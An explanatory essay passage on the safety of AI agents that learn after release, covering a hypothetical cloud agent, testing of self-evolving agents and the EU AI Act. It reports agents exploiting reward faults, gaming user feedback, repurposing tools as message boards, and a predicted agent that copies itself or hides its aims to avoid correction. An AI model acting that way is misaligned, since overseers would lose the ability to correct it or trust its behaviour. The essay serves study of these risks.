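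Software is also easy to copy, so the company could duplicate its cloud accounts, fill the copy with invented customer data, and let the agent make its early mistakes there. The copy would run the same programs as the original, so it should be more faithful than most simulators of a physical plant, although it would have no real customers. The supplier can also restore an earlier version of the model exactly, which isn't possible with a robot whose gears have worn.

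A broader argument comes from the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years. The rewards would come from measured results, such as exam scores or carbon dioxide levels, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. They acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret, but they see three possible safety benefits:

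- Adaptation: a fixed system can become unsuitable when hardware fails or society changes, while a learning agent can adjust. It could also detect that its behaviour is causing concern or distress, and change it.
- Correctable rewards: the reward function can itself learn from users. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the combination. If an agent that maximised paperclip production began to alarm people, its reward could change before it used up the Earth's resources.
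- Slow physical experiments: a new drug still needs trials that take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Silver and Sutton add that none of this guarantees perfect alignment.

The deployments partly support the first two benefits. BCOOLER compensated for a disagreement between two temperature sensors, while the fixed policy in the German factory could not learn from its poor results. Cursor corrected faults in Composer's rewards by trial and error, but its staff made the corrections, after the model had learned to exploit the faults.

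### What trial and error cannot correct

As with RAX, each lesson would come only after a first mistake, and some of the cloud agent's mistakes would be permanent. Staff can restart a server that the agent stopped by accident, but they cannot recall an email containing customer records, may not recover a payment, and can undo a deletion only if a backup survives. The agent's commands take effect in seconds, so it lacks the protection that slowness gives physical experiments.

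An April 2025 blog post, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, raises this objection about much more capable agents. Many reinforcement learning agents choose plans using a learned estimate of reward, and the real reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted. If an agent plans to copy itself to outside computers or edit its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

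The post also argues that an agent can game user feedback like any other reward. An agent rewarded for the number of steps a user takes could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for signs of happiness could force people to show them. Using feedback to choose among many reward functions does not help if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour. The GPT-4o update was a much milder example of the problem with user feedback.

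Developers usually deal with such faults by training an agent, watching what it does and changing the reward or the training if they dislike the result. Cursor did this with Composer. The post predicts that this cycle will keep working for some time, then fail catastrophically once an agent can anticipate the correction and hide its aims to avoid it. In the comments, its author expects the cycle to keep working for systems like OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. The warning concerns future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. None of the nine cases tests that prediction.

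The author also concedes that an agent that learns continually should spend little of its time in unfamiliar situations, because a situation is no longer new once the agent has learned from it. The author names two exceptions: irreversible actions, and situations that the agent deliberately avoids exploring. A company would want its cloud agent to avoid exploring deletions and payments, so the agent would have the least experience of the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

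An open-ended agent can also do things its designers never considered. OpenAI's agents used their package-storage tool as a message board, which few people would have thought to prohibit. More general knowledge helps an agent predict harm, but it also helps the agent find unintended uses for its tools.

### Exploration accidents and ordinary errors

An agent that is not learning can also delete a database, so not every accident with an agent is evidence about exploration. It helps to ask whether a frozen copy of the agent, with the same job, would have been as likely to do the same thing. The answer separates three kinds of event:

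- Exploration accident: the agent tries something uncertain and learns from the result. The clearest example is the cabinet collision that Huang and colleagues report.
- Learned fault: training or a stored note has made a harmful action more likely. Composer's broken tool calls belong here.
- Ordinary error: the frozen copy would have been just as likely to make the mistake. The PocketOS deletion appears to be one.

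ROME's network traffic is hard to classify because it is unclear whether training made it more common. Chen and colleagues discuss the Hugging Face breach as an example of how an incident can spread from one part of a system to another, even when an agent's changes to itself are not the cause. Such cases are useful evidence about permissions and backups, which have to work whatever the reason for a harmful command, but they reveal little about the added danger of learning.

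The supplier could measure that danger by giving similar jobs to a learning agent and a frozen copy. If the learning agent caused 12 incidents in 100,000 jobs and the frozen one caused 9, the difference of 3 would be smaller than its standard error, √(12 + 9), or about 4.6, so it could easily be chance. With a million jobs each and the same rates, the difference would be 30 and the standard error about 14.5, which is barely enough to suggest a real effect.

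### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Researchers call agents that revise themselves from experience "self-evolving". *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) lists the model, memory, tools and workflow as four parts that can change. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may also rewrite parts of the procedure that changes it. A safety test of the model alone is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will behave after a month of use.

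One approach is to test the agent before and after it learns. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents that gathered experience on websites and in simulated households, and measured how often attacks or harmful requests succeeded. The household agents learned only from harmless tasks, then received a separate set of harmful instructions. Chen and colleagues report that experience from harmless tasks can make agents less safe in both settings, so screening out malicious data would not be enough.

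Another approach is to change the work while the agent is learning. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) gives agents sequences of tasks in which the subject, the way of working or the whole environment shifts, and then combines these shifts. One method it tests can edit the agent's instructions, memory, skills and controller code. The study tests whether agents keep learning effectively, but the same design could test safety. For the cloud agent, a tester could change what the label "test" means and see whether the agent still deletes the servers.

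Repairs need testing too. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to prove a weakness, but proving a repair requires checking everywhere the bad lesson might be used again. Suppose the cloud agent turns its rule about test servers into a clean-up script, and another team's agent copies the script. Neither deleting the original note nor restoring an older model would remove the two scripts. A proper test would remove the lesson and everything derived from it, let the agent resume learning, and check whether the behaviour returns. Chen and colleagues found little evidence of this kind in the research they reviewed.

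Companies are also building tools to compare agent versions in real use. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes one that uses both live traffic and prepared test sets. Microsoft (2026) connects records of live use to regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that worked. It warns that an agent can become less accurate even if its code doesn't change, because users start making new kinds of requests. Live comparisons can catch problems that prepared tests miss, but they are also experiments on customers.

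A slower cycle would make all these tests easier and leave time for the human oversight that Gazi and colleagues emphasise. The cloud agent could propose lessons during the week and apply only those that staff approve. Reviewing 200 lessons a week at three minutes each would take ten hours, which seems manageable for one company. No one could review changes to a model's weights in this way.

### Rules for systems that learn after release

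Some AI labs' safeguards, such as OpenAI's commitment to block releases over bad behaviour, apply only when there is a release to block. An agent that learns by writing notes can change between releases, so such a commitment would not cover everything it learns.

The EU's AI Act directly addresses continued learning only in systems it classifies as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. Providers must assess these systems before release and again after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains this as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

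According to the European Commission's *Article 43* and *Recital 128*, changes from continued learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. According to *Recital 155*, providers also need to monitor systems after release, partly to deal with risks that emerge from continued learning.

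The legal exception would suit a chiller controller. Its provider could state that the controller retrains every day within the same 12 ranges, and could assess the worst settings those ranges allow. The cloud agent's provider would probably struggle to write a comparable statement, because the agent's future scripts are unknown. The exception therefore depends on much the same condition as the industrial safeguards, namely that someone can describe the possible behaviour in advance.

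A planned change to one system can still disrupt others that depend on it. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to others that advise on anaesthesia and monitor for complications. An update that stays within the declared plan may improve the first system but give the others scores unlike those they were validated on. A cloud agent that reorganised its notes could similarly disrupt other agents that relied on them.

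General-purpose systems fit the rules less well, because they have no initial assessment to compare a change with. Schnurr notes that an agent might drift into a high-risk activity through its own actions, even if no one deployed it for that purpose, and considers the present rule poorly suited to such cases.

The Act is also unclear about experiments on users. It exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but Schnurr finds no apparent equivalent for general-purpose models. A strict reading could burden every company that compares two versions on its users, while a loose one could exempt experiments that put people at risk.

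The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the postponed deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The amendment specifies that software intended only to optimise performance or efficiency does not serve a safety function. An energy-saving chiller controller would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, and so would the cloud agent, unless the company used it for something like screening job applicants.
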